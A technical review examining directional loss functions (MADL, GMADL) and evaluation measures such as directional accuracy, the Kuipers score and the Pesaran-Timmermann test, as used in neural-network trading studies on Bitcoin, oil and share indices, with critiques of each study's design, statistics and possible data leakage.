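Training usually adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. It finds that direction from the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when each weight moves slightly. Under MADL, a small change in a weight might move a forecast from 0.30 to 0.31 per cent, which changes neither the forecast's sign nor the loss. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined where a forecast crosses zero, because the loss jumps there.

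MADL is flat on either side of zero, which is a serious problem in training because a zero gradient gives the fitting procedure no direction to move in. This doesn't matter for selection, where the analyst only compares the scores of finished models. The flat stretches are a bigger obstacle to training than the lack of a derivative at zero, which Michańków, Sakowski and Ślepaczuk (2024) acknowledged in a later paper, *Generalized Mean Absolute Directional Loss as a Solution to Overfitting*.

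### Two losses for settings and two for training

For the 2023 experiment, Michańków and colleagues trained the LSTM on about four years of daily returns, tested it on the following year, and then moved the window forward. The oil prices came from USO, an exchange-traded fund that tracks crude oil. The strategy went long or short each day according to the sign of the forecast for the next day.

They chose the hyperparameters on the first in-sample period only, once with MADL and once with MAE:

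| Setting | Chosen by MADL | Chosen by MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the three layers | 512 / 256 / 128 | 64 / 32 / 16 |
| Dropout rate | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| L2 penalty | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Learning rate | 2.15 | 0.0015 |
| Epochs | 300 | 200 |

Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training, and the L2 penalty discourages large weights. Both are meant to prevent overfitting. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

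If the network's only input is the past return, the settings chosen using MADL give it about 2 million weights, and those chosen using MAE give it about 32,000. The training window has 1,460 observations for Bitcoin and 1,008 for oil, so even the smaller network has many more weights than observations.

Michańków and colleagues then trained networks with each set of hyperparameters on each loss, giving four combinations. Their information ratio is the compounded annual return divided by the annual standard deviation, so it is close to a Sharpe ratio with a risk-free rate of zero.

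| Settings chosen by | Trained on | Bitcoin return | Bitcoin ratio | Bitcoin trades | Oil return | Oil ratio | Oil trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADL | MADL | 109.9% | 1.26 | 306 | 5.3% | 0.14 | 731 |
| MADL | MAE | 99.9% | 1.14 | 4 | -22.7% | -0.60 | 11 |
| MAE | MAE | 44.3% | 0.51 | 330 | -17.0% | -0.45 | 402 |
| MAE | MADL | 4.1% | 0.05 | 320 | 4.2% | 0.11 | 692 |
| Buy and hold | | 91.3% | 1.04 | 2 | -10.6% | -0.28 | 2 |

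Using MADL for both steps gave the best result on both assets and clearly beat using MAE for both steps. Michańków and colleagues conclude that MADL helps select better hyperparameters, but the results from using MADL for one step and MAE for the other make that doubtful.

On Bitcoin, the choice of hyperparameters seems to matter more than the training loss. The two combinations with hyperparameters chosen by MADL have an average ratio of 1.20, against 0.28 for the two with hyperparameters chosen by MAE. The averages by training loss are closer, at 0.66 for MADL and 0.83 for MAE. On oil, the training loss seems to matter more. Training on MADL gives an average ratio of 0.13, against -0.53 for training on MAE, while the averages for the two sets of hyperparameters are almost the same, at -0.23 for MADL and -0.17 for MAE. If choosing by MADL simply gave better hyperparameters, it should have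 helped on oil too.

The Bitcoin result for the strategy that used MADL to choose hyperparameters and MAE to train the model is also weak evidence of forecasting skill. The strategy made only four trades, and its returns had a correlation of about 0.9 with Bitcoin's own. It earned 99.9 per cent a year mostly by holding Bitcoin while the price rose. On oil, the same strategy made 11 trades and lost more than the one that used MAE for both.

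### The learning rate of 2.15

A learning rate of 2.15 is more than 2,000 times the usual default of 0.001 for Adam, the fitting method the study used. Adam rescales its steps so that their typical size is close to the learning rate, however steep the loss is. At 2.15, a single step can move a weight by about 2, when most weights in a network start well below 1.

The number could be a misprint, but Michańków, Sakowski and Ślepaczuk (2025), in *Alternative Loss Function in Evaluation of Transformer Models*, again trained an LSTM on MADL with a very high learning rate, 0.5. The zero gradient may explain why such a high rate was chosen. Standard deep-learning software assigns the sign function a slope of zero, so if the researchers coded MADL as they print it, the returns did not affect the training steps, and only the L2 penalty changed the weights. A small learning rate would have moved the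 network slowly from its random starting point, while a very high one would have made it jump between very different sets of weights, some of which would have had a good MADL by chance.

In the 2025 study, the researchers kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest loss. Under this explanation, MADL did not guide the training, but it was used to select the best network from a random search of up to 300. Such a search can find a useful model, but it can just as easily find one that scored well by chance. None of the papers describes a substitute gradient that would rule out this explanation.

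The high learning rate would also explain the four trades. Because MAE has a gradient, training would take steps of about 2, which would saturate the LSTM's units and leave the forecasts almost unchanged from day to day. Few analysts would train on MAE with a learning rate that high.

The two-by-two design is flawed because it used each set of settings with both training losses, although the best learning rate depends on the loss. A cleaner test would train many networks on MAE, select one by MAE and another by MADL, and compare their later trading results, so that any difference would come from selection alone.

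### Dates, costs and chance

The paper gives its data period as 1 April 2023 to 31 December 2021, but the end date is earlier than the start date. Changing the start year to 2013 does not fix the error, because that period has about 3,200 days and the Bitcoin results cover 4,107.

More seriously, the observation counts are too large for every day to be out-of-sample. For Bitcoin, 4,107 out-of-sample days plus a training window of 1,460 days would require just over 15 years of data, but Bitcoin has existed only since January 2009 and the paper appeared in September 2023. The oil figures add up to about 19.5 years of trading days, but USO began trading only in 2006. Either the counts are wrong or the results include days from the first training window. Including those days would favour MADL, because a model fitted to maximise trading returns on certain days will look profitable on them.

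The paper does not mention transaction costs. They would change the Bitcoin results little. If each trade reverses a one-unit position, a cost of 0.1 per cent per unit traded would reduce the return of MADL throughout from 110 to about 99 per cent a year. MAE throughout made slightly more trades and would lose a similar share. On oil, the 731 trades average about 47 a year, and a cost of only 0.054 per cent per unit traded would wipe out the profit.

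If the counts are accurate, the Bitcoin test lasted 11.3 years and the oil test 15.5. The information ratios of the strategies using MADL throughout and MAE throughout differ by 0.75 on Bitcoin and 0.59 on oil. If the two strategies' returns are unrelated, Lo's approximation gives standard errors of about 0.42 and 0.36 for these gaps, so neither gap reaches two standard errors. Compounding also widens the Bitcoin gap, which falls to about 0.43, or one standard error, when calculated from average returns.

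Michańków and colleagues also estimated each strategy's alpha, the part of its average return that does not come from moving with the asset. The strategy that used MADL throughout had an alpha of 0.29 per cent a day on Bitcoin (t = 4.0) and 0.04 per cent a day on oil, which is not significant (p = 0.22). The Bitcoin alpha is the strongest result in the paper, but if the results include training days, it is also the one they would inflate most.

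The paper reports one result for each combination. An LSTM starts from random weights, so training it again with the same settings can give different signals and a different profit. Without repeated runs, readers cannot tell how much of the difference between 110 and 4 per cent a year comes from the loss functions and how much from the starting weights.

### GMADL, the smooth version

The 2024 paper replaces the sign function with a smooth curve. The Generalized Mean Absolute Directional Loss, or GMADL, is

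$$\text{GMADL}=-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a\,f_tr_t)}-\frac12\right)|r_t|^b.$$

The fraction rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $f_tr_t$ goes from very negative to very positive. The parameter $a$ sets how steeply it rises near $f_tr_t=0$, and $b$ sets how much extra weight large returns receive. With $b=1$ and an extremely large $a$, GMADL becomes half of MADL. With any moderate $a$, GMADL has a usable gradient, so a network can be trained on it as usual.

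The values of $a$ in use are too small to imitate the sign function, at least if returns enter the formula as fractions. Five-minute Bitcoin returns have a standard deviation of about 0.0022. With a forecast and a return of that size and $a=100$, the exponent is only 0.0005. The curve is almost a straight line there, and each period's loss is approximately

$$-\frac a4\,f_tr_t\,|r_t|^b.$$

This loss does depend on the size of the forecast. Doubling a forecast doubles the reward if it is correct and the penalty if it is wrong. The reward levels off only when forecasts reach several hundred per cent. GMADL would need an $a$ of about a million to behave like MADL on these returns.

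GMADL therefore does not push forecasts towards zero, but it also does not fit their size to the size of the returns. A forecast of +0.5 per cent from a network trained on GMADL is a signal to buy, not an estimate that the return will be 0.5 per cent.

The parameter $b$ can also make GMADL favour unprofitable trades. Michańków and colleagues introduced it to make training favour large moves, which can cover the cost of a trade. Suppose a return is +0.2 per cent with probability 0.9 and -1 per cent with probability 0.1. The mean is +0.08 per cent, so MADL favours buying. With $b=2$ and a very large $a$, each outcome counts in proportion to its square. The rise then has a weight of $0.9\times0.2^2=0.036$ and the fall a weight of $0.1\times1^2=0.1$, so GMADL favours selling short, which loses money on average. With a small $a$, each outcome counts in proportion to its cube, and GMADL favours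 selling even more strongly.

The paper's abstract states that GMADL gives better results than MSE-type losses for any asset class and any level of model complexity, but the paper contains no experiments. It leaves its results to a second version and an explicit penalty for transaction costs to future research.

### Three losses on high-frequency Bitcoin data

The most detailed test of GMADL is by Stefaniuk and Ślepaczuk (2025), in *Informer In Algorithmic Investment Strategies on High Frequency Bitcoin Data*. They trained the Informer, a transformer built for long time series, to forecast Bitcoin's return over the next 5, 15 or 30 minutes. The inputs included prices, trading volume, recent volatility, a stock-market volatility index and a cryptocurrency sentiment index.

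They compared RMSE, GMADL with $a=100$ and $b=2$, and a quantile loss. The quantile loss trains the network to forecast 13 quantiles of the return distribution, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, using the linlin penalties from Granger's work on asymmetric costs.

For each loss and interval, the study tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the one with the lowest value of that loss on the validation data. It did this only for the first of six periods and reused the chosen settings in the other five. Each period had two years of data for training and validation, followed by six months for testing.

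The trading rule went long when the forecast rose above one threshold and short when it fell below another, rather than simply following the forecast's sign. Otherwise it usually kept its existing position. The researchers chose the thresholds by trading performance on the held-back data, so trading results influenced all three strategies, including the one trained on RMSE. Each unit bought or sold cost 0.1 per cent, and a switch from long to short counted as two position changes.

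| Interval | Training loss | Annual return | Information ratio | Position changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | RMSE | -13.9% | -0.92 | 16 |
| | Quantile | -1.5% | -0.03 | 3,395 |
| | GMADL | 115.9% | 2.13 | 846 |
| 15 minutes | RMSE | 14.9% | 0.43 | 16 |
| | Quantile | -1.9% | -0.05 | 824 |
| | GMADL | 49.7% | 0.94 | 362 |
| 30 minutes | RMSE | 40.4% | 0.80 | 34 |
| | Quantile | -14.5% | -0.39 | 1,783 |
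| | GMADL | 31.8% | 0.87 | 811 |

Buying and holding Bitcoin returned 13.1 per cent a year, with a ratio of 0.23. At 30-minute intervals, RMSE and GMADL did about equally well. A simple rule based on the relative strength index, which compares recent rises with recent falls, beat both with a ratio of 1.44. As the interval shortened, GMADL improved and RMSE got worse.

#### Why the RMSE strategy hardly traded

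The smallest threshold in the search was 0.1 per cent, which is very large for a five-minute forecast. If a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with returns and are scaled to minimise squared error, their standard deviation is about 0.011 per cent. A forecast would then have to be nine standard deviations from zero to trigger a trade. Stefaniuk and Ślepaczuk confirm that the RMSE forecasts at 5 and 15 minutes were smaller than the fee.

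The five-minute RMSE strategy therefore took no position in four of the six test periods. Almost all of its loss came from one period, when it was short more than half the time while Bitcoin rose by 44 per cent. It changed position only 16 times, so this result is very weak evidence of how well the model could predict direction.

GMADL forecasts have no fixed scale, so they can pass the same thresholds more easily. Part of GMADL's advantage may come from this rather than from better signals. Thresholds set relative to the spread of each model's forecasts would have made the comparison fairer. (An RMSE model that predicts a gain smaller than the fee is right not to trade for a single five-minute period. The strategies here could hold a position for much longer.)

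The GMADL strategy held its positions for much longer. Its 846 position changes amount to about 423 positions, which lasted 2.2 days on average. The profit therefore came from price moves over days, while the training loss scored forecasts of the next five minutes.

#### How fees decided the ranking

Before fees, the quantile model had the best five-minute result of the three. Without fees, its portfolio would have grown to about 28 times its starting value, compared with about 23 times for GMADL. Its result after fees looks poor because the strategy paid the 0.1 per cent fee 3,395 times, which reduced its final value by about 97 per cent.

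Trading always has costs, so GMADL still gave the better strategy at five minutes. But its ranking against the quantile loss there depended on how often each strategy traded, and both the thresholds and the training loss affect trading frequency. At 15 and 30 minutes, GMADL would have beaten the quantile loss even without fees.

#### The test periods and the significance test

Stefaniuk and Ślepaczuk checked their best result by dividing the same three-year test period in different ways and retraining the five-minute GMADL model each time. In another check, they kept the original six periods and varied the length of the validation data used to choose the thresholds.

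| Change | Annual return | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 6 test periods, 6 months of validation | 115.9% | 2.13 |
| 3 test periods | 46.2% | 0.90 |
| 12 test periods | 27.6% | 0.52 |
| 3 months of validation | 35.8% | 0.68 |
| 9 months of validation | 81.6% | 1.68 |
| 12 months of validation | 54.2% | 1.04 |

Every version beat buying and holding, which is some evidence of skill. But the original choice gave the highest return of the six, and retraining twice as often reduced the return by three-quarters. Stefaniuk and Ślepaczuk accept that the excellent result may have been an isolated event. They did not repeat these checks for RMSE, so it is unclear whether GMADL would still outperform it in the other versions.

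They also report a t-statistic of 376 for the difference between GMADL's information ratio and that of buying and holding. The test gets a standard error of 0.005 by dividing by the square root of the number of five-minute intervals (311,040), although the ratios are annual. Lo's approximation gives a standard error of about 0.8 for the difference between two unrelated strategies over three years of data. The difference of 1.90 is therefore about 2.3 standard errors, or about 1.4 if the ratios are calculated from average returns instead of compounded ones. Neither figure corrects for the fact that the researchers picked the best strategy after seeing the results.

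#### Two versions of the 30-minute result

An earlier version of the study, *Informer in Algorithmic Investment Strategies on High Frequency Bitcoin Data* (Stefaniuk and Ślepaczuk, 2024), compared only GMADL and the quantile loss. Its GMADL results at 5 and 15 minutes match the later ones. But at 30 minutes, GMADL lost 6.0 per cent a year in the 2024 version and gained 31.8 per cent in the 2025 version. The 2025 version does not explain the change.

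For all six 30-minute test periods, the thresholds listed under GMADL in 2024 are identical to those listed under RMSE in 2025. Each set came from a search over 4,096 combinations, so the match is almost certainly not a coincidence. Two tables may have been mixed up, or some results may belong to a different loss from the one named. If the 2024 figure is the right one for GMADL, RMSE did far better at 30 minutes. The discrepancy does not affect the five-minute result.

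### Transformers and LSTMs trained on MADL

In the 2025 Transformer study, Michańków and colleagues returned to the original MADL and daily data. They trained a transformer and an LSTM on three cryptocurrencies, the S&P 500 and the shares of JPMorgan and Exxon Mobil. The models could only buy or stay out of the market. The share tests covered almost 20 years and the cryptocurrency tests eight to nine.

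| Asset | Buy and hold | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| JPMorgan | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Exxon Mobil | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Bitcoin | 1.24 | 1.47 | 1.97 |
| Ethereum | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Litecoin | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The transformer had the highest information ratio on all six assets, but both networks in the comparison were trained on MADL. Without a version trained on MAE or MSE, the results cannot show whether MADL helped.

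The researchers describe the transformer's results as significantly better than the LSTM's but report no significance test. On the S&P 500, the two ratios differ by 0.04, while the standard error of each is about 0.22. The differences are larger for cryptocurrencies, but these assets tend to rise and fall together, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

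This paper does not mention transaction costs either. The transformer changed its S&P 500 position 1,698 times, or about 86 times a year. A cost of 0.006 per cent per trade would reduce the transformer's information ratio to that of buying and holding.

### Independent tests

All of these results come from one research group at the University of Warsaw. Michańków, Sakowski and Ślepaczuk first proposed MADL in a 2022 study of Bitcoin and the S&P 500, and Ślepaczuk also co-wrote both versions of the Informer study. The group used MADL again to train an LSTM on share indices in *Hedging Properties of Algorithmic Investment Strategies using Long Short-Term Memory* (2023). That paper rejects RMSE and MAE for judging trading models because they measure only the accuracy of point forecasts.

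*Improving Forecasting Accuracy of Stock Market Indices Utilizing Attention-Based LSTM Networks*, by other researchers, introduces asymmetric losses meant to improve directional accuracy and compares them with MSE, MAE and other recent losses on 33 years of data from three US share indices. It tests a different set of losses from MADL and evaluates them mainly by direction, so its results do not confirm MADL's trading profits.

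## Large 2026 model comparisons: what directional accuracy misses

Directional accuracy is the usual alternative to MAE and RMSE for judging a trading model, but it can mislead too. In a market that rises most of the time, someone who always predicts a rise gets a high score without any skill. The measure also counts a correct call on a tiny move the same as one on a huge move.

### Nine architectures in 918 experiments

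*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) compared nine kinds of neural network on hourly prices of four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four share indices. Each network predicted every hourly price over the next 4 or 24 hours. Saidd used MSE for both training and selection. The study used 270 runs to choose hyperparameters and 648 final runs, one for each combination of network, asset, horizon and three random starting points. The test data were the last 15 per cent of each series, or about 4,500 hours.

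RMSE separated the networks clearly. A convolutional network called ModernTCN had the lowest RMSE in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon, and 33 of the 36 differences between pairs of networks were statistically significant. The random starting point made almost no difference. Yet average directional accuracy was 50.08 per cent, about the same as tossing a coin.

| Network | Average RMSE rank | RMSE, Bitcoin, 4 hours | Directional accuracy, cryptocurrencies, 4 hours |
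|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.33 | 732 | 50.04% |
| PatchTST | 2.00 | 731 | 50.07% |
| DLinear | 4.96 | 772 | 49.70% |
| TimesNet | 7.71 | 794 | 50.57% |
| Autoformer | 7.83 | 1,285 | 50.41% |
| LSTM | 7.96 | 8,030 | 49.73% |

If no network can predict direction, the RMSE ranking mostly reflects how far each network's forecasts are from the latest price. A forecast of no change then has the lowest MSE, as the zero forecast does for Bitcoin returns, and any other forecast increases the MSE by the average square of its predicted moves. If ModernTCN did as well as a no-change forecast on Bitcoin, Autoformer's RMSE of 1,285 would mean that its predictions were typically about $1,056 away from the latest price. A trader would gain nothing by switching from Autoformer to ModernTCN, except perhaps fewer needless trades.

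Saidd did not include a no-change forecast, so it is unclear whether even the best network beat one. The way errors grew with the forecast length suggests that the best networks performed much like a no-change forecast. If prices follow a random walk, the squared error of a no-change forecast grows in proportion to the number of hours ahead. Averaged over all the hours predicted, it is five times as large for a 24-hour forecast as for a 4-hour one, so the RMSE is 124 per cent higher. ModernTCN's RMSE rose by 121 to 122 per cent on Bitcoin, the euro-dollar rate and the Dow Jones index. However, a network whose RMSE was always 10 per cent higher than that of a no-change forecast would show the same growth, so only a direct comparison could show whether any network did better. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, treat the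 no-change forecast as the baseline that any short-term price model must beat.

The 50.08 per cent is also weaker evidence against directional skill than it looks because, as in the FTSE 100 example, Saidd's formula compares each predicted price with the previous predicted price, not with the latest actual price. Suppose Bitcoin stands at 100 and a network predicts 103, 102 and 101 for the next three hours, but the price goes to 101, 102 and 103. A trader who bought at 100 on any of those forecasts would have made money, but the formula would count both predicted changes between hours as wrong.

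Even a useful edge would be hard to detect in a test of this size. With 4,500 hours, one asset's directional accuracy has a standard error of up to 0.75 percentage points. In the CZAR paper's Gaussian model, predicting the direction of hourly returns correctly 51.3 per cent of the time was enough for an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3 before costs, but 51.3 per cent is less than two standard errors above 50 per cent.

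Saidd suggests that training on MSE might push directional accuracy towards 50 per cent by shrinking the forecasts. Shrinkage alone cannot do this, because halving every predicted move leaves its direction unchanged.

### TimesFM and the rule that always predicts a rise

In share markets, 50 per cent is often the wrong benchmark for directional accuracy. In *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, Cheung (2026) tested TimesFM, a large Google forecasting model already trained on other time series. Cheung had fine-tuned it on share prices with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and an early version seemed to predict the direction of prices with about 80 per cent accuracy.

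The original directional accuracy was 77.8 per cent, but it came from about 45 forecasts, so its standard error was about 6 percentage points. Cheung repeated the test with many more shares and a horizon of 128 trading days, or about six months. The model predicted the direction correctly 62.6 per cent of the time, but 70.4 per cent of the prices rose, so predicting a rise every time would have been more accurate.

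Cheung therefore reports excess accuracy, the model's directional accuracy minus that of the always-up rule on the same shares and dates. The main test covered the NASDAQ-100 and the S&P 500 in three periods between 2020 and 2026. Cheung kept about a fifth of the shares out of training, and the table gives results for these shares in percentage points.

| Trading days ahead | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
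| NASDAQ-100, fine-tuned | +3.6 | -2.4 | +0.1 | -8.1 |
| NASDAQ-100, original TimesFM | -4.7 | -5.3 | -6.2 | -15.1 |
| S&P 500, fine-tuned | +0.4 | +0.2 | -0.5 | -1.7 |
| S&P 500, one adapter per sector | -3.1 | -3.9 | -4.5 | -5.9 |
| S&P 500, original TimesFM | -2.4 | -7.4 | -8.0 | -12.5 |

The fine-tuned model had the best result, +6.1 points on the NASDAQ-100 at four days. The confidence interval for that result included zero, as did the model's intervals at every other horizon. Both lists contain only companies that were in the index when Cheung collected the data. This leaves out many that did badly, so the always-up rule looks better than it would have been in practice.

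Cheung used McNemar's test to check whether a difference in accuracy is more than chance. The test uses only the cases where exactly one of the two forecasters is right, and tests whether those cases split evenly between them. When a model is compared with the always-up rule, these are the cases where the model predicted a fall, so the model was right if the price fell and the rule was right if it rose.

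At 128 days on the S&P 500 there were only 5, 5 and 20 such cases in the three test periods, out of a few hundred forecasts in each. The fine-tuned model's forecasts were almost identical to those of the always-up rule, which explains why its excess accuracy was so close to zero. Having so few cases also gives the test very little power. With five cases, the two-sided p-value is 6.25 per cent even if all five favour the same forecaster, and Cheung makes no claim of significance at this horizon.

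The ranking by MAE is somewhat different. On the S&P 500, the fine-tuned model had an MAE of 15.15, compared with 16.31 for the original TimesFM and 15.56 for the always-up forecast. Cheung says that fine-tuning did not beat the simple forecasts, but the fine-tuned model's MAE was 2.6 per cent lower than that of the always-up forecast. Its directional accuracy did not improve at the longer horizons. On the NASDAQ-100, the always-up forecast had a slightly lower MAE than the fine-tuned model, at 24.91 compared with 25.15.

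Cheung concludes that the fine-tuned model did not produce a positive risk-adjusted return, but gives no trading figures. This conclusion is puzzling for the 128-day forecasts on the S&P 500. About two-thirds of those prices rose, and a trader who followed a model that nearly always predicted a rise would have earned about the same as someone who held the shares. Cheung may mean other horizons, or returns above the market's.

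### Correcting for the base rate

Excess accuracy has a flaw of its own, because a forecaster with real skill can score below the always-up rule. Suppose a price rises in 70 of 100 periods, about the rate in Cheung's recreated test, and a forecaster makes these predictions:

| | Price rose | Price fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rise | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| Predicted fall | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

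The forecaster is right 67 times, so excess accuracy is -3 points. But the forecasts do contain information, since the price rose after 85 per cent of the predicted rises and only 53 per cent of the predicted falls.

The Kuipers score measures this information. It is the share of rises that the forecaster predicted, $H$, minus the share of falls that the forecaster wrongly predicted as rises, $F$:

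$$K=H-F=\frac{45}{70}-\frac{8}{30}=0.38.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1. Someone who always predicts a rise has $H=F=1$ and scores 0, as does someone who always predicts a fall or guesses at random. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of rises and the share of falls predicted correctly. It equals $(1+K)/2$, so it contains the same information as $K$. Here it is 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always predicting a rise.

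Cheung calculated balanced accuracy but does not report the figures. They would be most useful for the original TimesFM, whose poor excess accuracy could mean either that it had no skill or that it predicted too many falls. The fine-tuned model's results at 128 days on the S&P 500 are less ambiguous, because it predicted so few falls in the first two test periods that its Kuipers score could hardly have exceeded 0.05.

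The Pesaran-Timmermann test, from 1992, shows whether a result like the one in the table could be luck. It compares the actual accuracy $A$ with the accuracy $A^*$ that the forecaster would expect if predictions and outcomes were unrelated. If $q$ is the share of periods with a predicted rise and $u$ the share with an actual rise,

$$A^*=qu+(1-q)(1-u)=0.53\times0.70+0.47\times0.30=0.512.$$

Apart from a tiny correction, the test statistic simplifies to

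$$\frac{A-A^*}{2\sqrt{q(1-q)\,u(1-u)/n}}=\frac{0.67-0.512}{0.0457}=3.5.$$

With a score of 3.5, this forecaster almost certainly has some skill. The numerator equals $2u(1-u)K$, so the test checks whether the Kuipers score is above zero. The formula assumes that the periods are independent. An analyst who pooled 107 shares over the same six months would get far too large a statistic, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

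An older test by Henriksson and Merton gives exact probabilities when there are few observations. *Qualitative Forecast Evaluation* (McIntosh and Dorfman, 1991) applied it to seven sets of hog-price forecasts for 12 periods, with eight rises and four falls. Three of the sets were right eight times out of 12, the same as the always-up rule. (The paper gives the rule's accuracy as 75 per cent, but eight out of 12 is 67 per cent.) Their Kuipers scores were 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. The best of the seven, an average of three forecasts, correctly predicted all four falls and five of the eight rises, and scored 0.625. It predicted seven falls in all, and seven predictions of a fall placed at random among the 12 periods would include all four actual falls 7.1 per cent of the time.

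### What a Kuipers score is worth

McIntosh and Dorfman cite Merton's proof that directional forecasts have positive value only if the share of rises predicted correctly and the share of falls predicted correctly add up to more than 1, which is equivalent to a Kuipers score above zero. How much the forecasts are worth depends on the size of the gains and losses.

Suppose a trader buys when the forecast is for a rise and otherwise stays out. Each rise earns $G$, each fall loses $L$, and trading is free. The average profit per period is

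$$uHG-(1-u)FL.$$

If the asset's average return is zero, then $uG=(1-u)L$ and the profit becomes $uG(H-F)$, or $uGK$. A perfect forecaster would earn $uG$, so the Kuipers score $K$ equals the share of that profit the trader captures.

Suppose each rise in the table is 0.3 per cent and each fall is 0.7 per cent, so that the average return is zero. The trader gains $45\times0.3$ and loses $8\times0.7$, for a total profit of 7.9 per cent. A perfect forecaster would make 21 per cent, and someone who always bought would make nothing.

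If rises and falls are both 0.5 per cent instead, the trader makes 18.5 per cent by following the forecasts but 20 per cent by always buying. The trader is now better off ignoring the forecasts, even though they and their Kuipers score are unchanged. Excess accuracy gives the right answer here because every move is the same size, while the Kuipers score does so when the average return is zero. Real assets usually fall between these two cases, so the trader has to compare the profit from following the forecasts with the profit from holding the asset.

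### Many small gains and a few large losses

Correcting for the base rate does not help if the forecaster is right about small moves and wrong about large ones. Suppose six correct calls earn 0.5 per cent each and four wrong calls cost 1 per cent each. Accuracy is 60 per cent, but the trader loses

$$4\times1-6\times0.5=1\text{ per cent}.$$

A forecaster who correctly predicts three of five price rises and three of five price falls has a Kuipers score of 0.2. These forecasts look informative but lose money, because they are right 60% of the time and, with these payoffs, the trader needs to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

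According to McIntosh and Dorfman, the Henriksson-Merton test assumes that the chance of a correct forecast does not depend on the size of the move. Models can violate this assumption, as the 15-minute Bitcoin model trained on absolute error did in the CZAR experiment.

### WaVeFuse: 70 per cent accuracy and 47 per cent winning days

A strategy can also make money while losing on most days. In *WaVeFuse*, Bohra and Vijay (2026) built a neural network that predicts the next day's closing value of a share index from smoothed prices and trading indicators. Their trading strategy buys the index when the forecast is above today's price, holds cash otherwise, and pays 0.1 per cent per trade.

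| Index | Directional accuracy | Winning days | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOSPI (South Korea) | 78.26% | 63.0% | 34.4% | 4.73 |
| DAX (Germany) | 70.51% | 46.6% | 13.3% | 1.96 |
| NYSE Composite (US) | 75.94% | 63.6% | 27.8% | 5.24 |
| Russell 2000 (US) | 71.23% | 55.3% | 22.9% | 2.83 |

On the DAX, the strategy won on fewer than half of the days it was invested, but its total gains were 1.62 times its total losses. The average gain on a winning day was therefore almost twice the average loss on a losing day.

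Bohra and Vijay attribute the gap between 70.51 and 46.6 per cent to correct calls on moves too small to cover the trading cost, but this cannot be the main reason. The strategy's returns had an annual standard deviation of 5.4 per cent, against 15.8 per cent for the index, which suggests that the strategy held the index on only about 12 per cent of days. If the same signals were right 70.51 per cent of the time, the DAX must have fallen on about 70 per cent of days, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.2 per cent a year earned by buying and holding it.

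The two figures come from different signals. Bohra and Vijay's directional accuracy compares tomorrow's forecast with today's forecast, but their trading rule compares it with today's actual price. If today's forecast was 15,700, the DAX closes at 16,000, and tomorrow's forecast is 15,750, the accuracy measure counts a predicted rise, but under the trading rule it is a predicted fall and the strategy stays in cash. Forecasts that are consistently too low can therefore score well on direction while producing very few trades. Bohra and Vijay report that their forecasts were too low in late 2023.

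The Sharpe ratios are much less certain than the paper suggests. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the DAX, 1.78 to 2.14, comes from combining an annual Sharpe ratio with a sample size in days. For 365 trading days, or about 1.45 years, Lo's approximation gives roughly 0.3 to 3.6.

### Could the smoothing reveal future prices?

Before training, Bohra and Vijay smooth the prices with a wavelet filter, which splits a series into slow and fast movements and removes much of the fast part. They apply it to a whole block of data at once, so the smoothed price for one day depends partly on prices from later days. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a guide to common mistakes, describes a closely related error as data leakage, which is smoothing a whole series before dividing it into training and test data.

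Bohra and Vijay split the data first, then smooth the training and validation blocks separately. They argue that this rules out any use of future information because the test period stays separate. The split keeps test prices out of the training data, but within each block the inputs still contain information about the following days. Bohra and Vijay do not make clear how they smoothed the test prices. If they also smoothed the test period as one block, the network's inputs could contain traces of the prices it was supposed to predict.

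A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose daily returns are random, and an analyst replaces each price with the average of the previous day's, the same day's and the next day's price. A model with no skill uses today's smoothed price as its forecast for tomorrow. The change from one forecast to the next is then

$$\frac{r_{t-1}+r_t+r_{t+1}}{3},$$

which includes tomorrow's return $r_{t+1}$. Its correlation with that return is $1/\sqrt3$, so for normally distributed returns, directional accuracy by Bohra and Vijay's measure would be

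$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin(1/\sqrt3)}{\pi}=69.6\text{ per cent}.$$

The calculation shows that a model could reach 70.51 per cent without any ability to forecast. It does not prove that the reported figure comes from leakage, because the paper's filter is more complicated than a three-day average.

Smoothing the outcomes can also inflate accuracy, even without future data. If the analyst averages the latest three prices, two successive changes in the average share two of their three returns. Predicting that the average will keep moving in the same direction is then right 73.2 per cent of the time, even though the price itself is unpredictable. Sitaula and Opitz identify smoothed test prices as one of three common practices that make stock forecasts look better than they are. The other two are leaving out the no-change forecast and reporting only the best of several runs.

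WaVeFuse's errors give further reason for doubt. Judging by the index's volatility, a no-change forecast of the DAX would have had an RMSE of about 156 points, but WaVeFuse's was 218. On the KOSPI, WaVeFuse's RMSE was 15, against about 22 for no change. That would mean the network explained more than half of the variance of daily price moves, which is extraordinary for a large share index. Bohra and Vijay say they tested WaVeFuse against a no-change forecast, but the test results they report compare it with XGBoost, another machine-learning model. Removing the smoothing increased WaVeFuse's MAE by 18.8 per cent on average, more than removing any other component. Smoothing could have reduced the error by removing useless noise, as they believe, or by leaking future prices.

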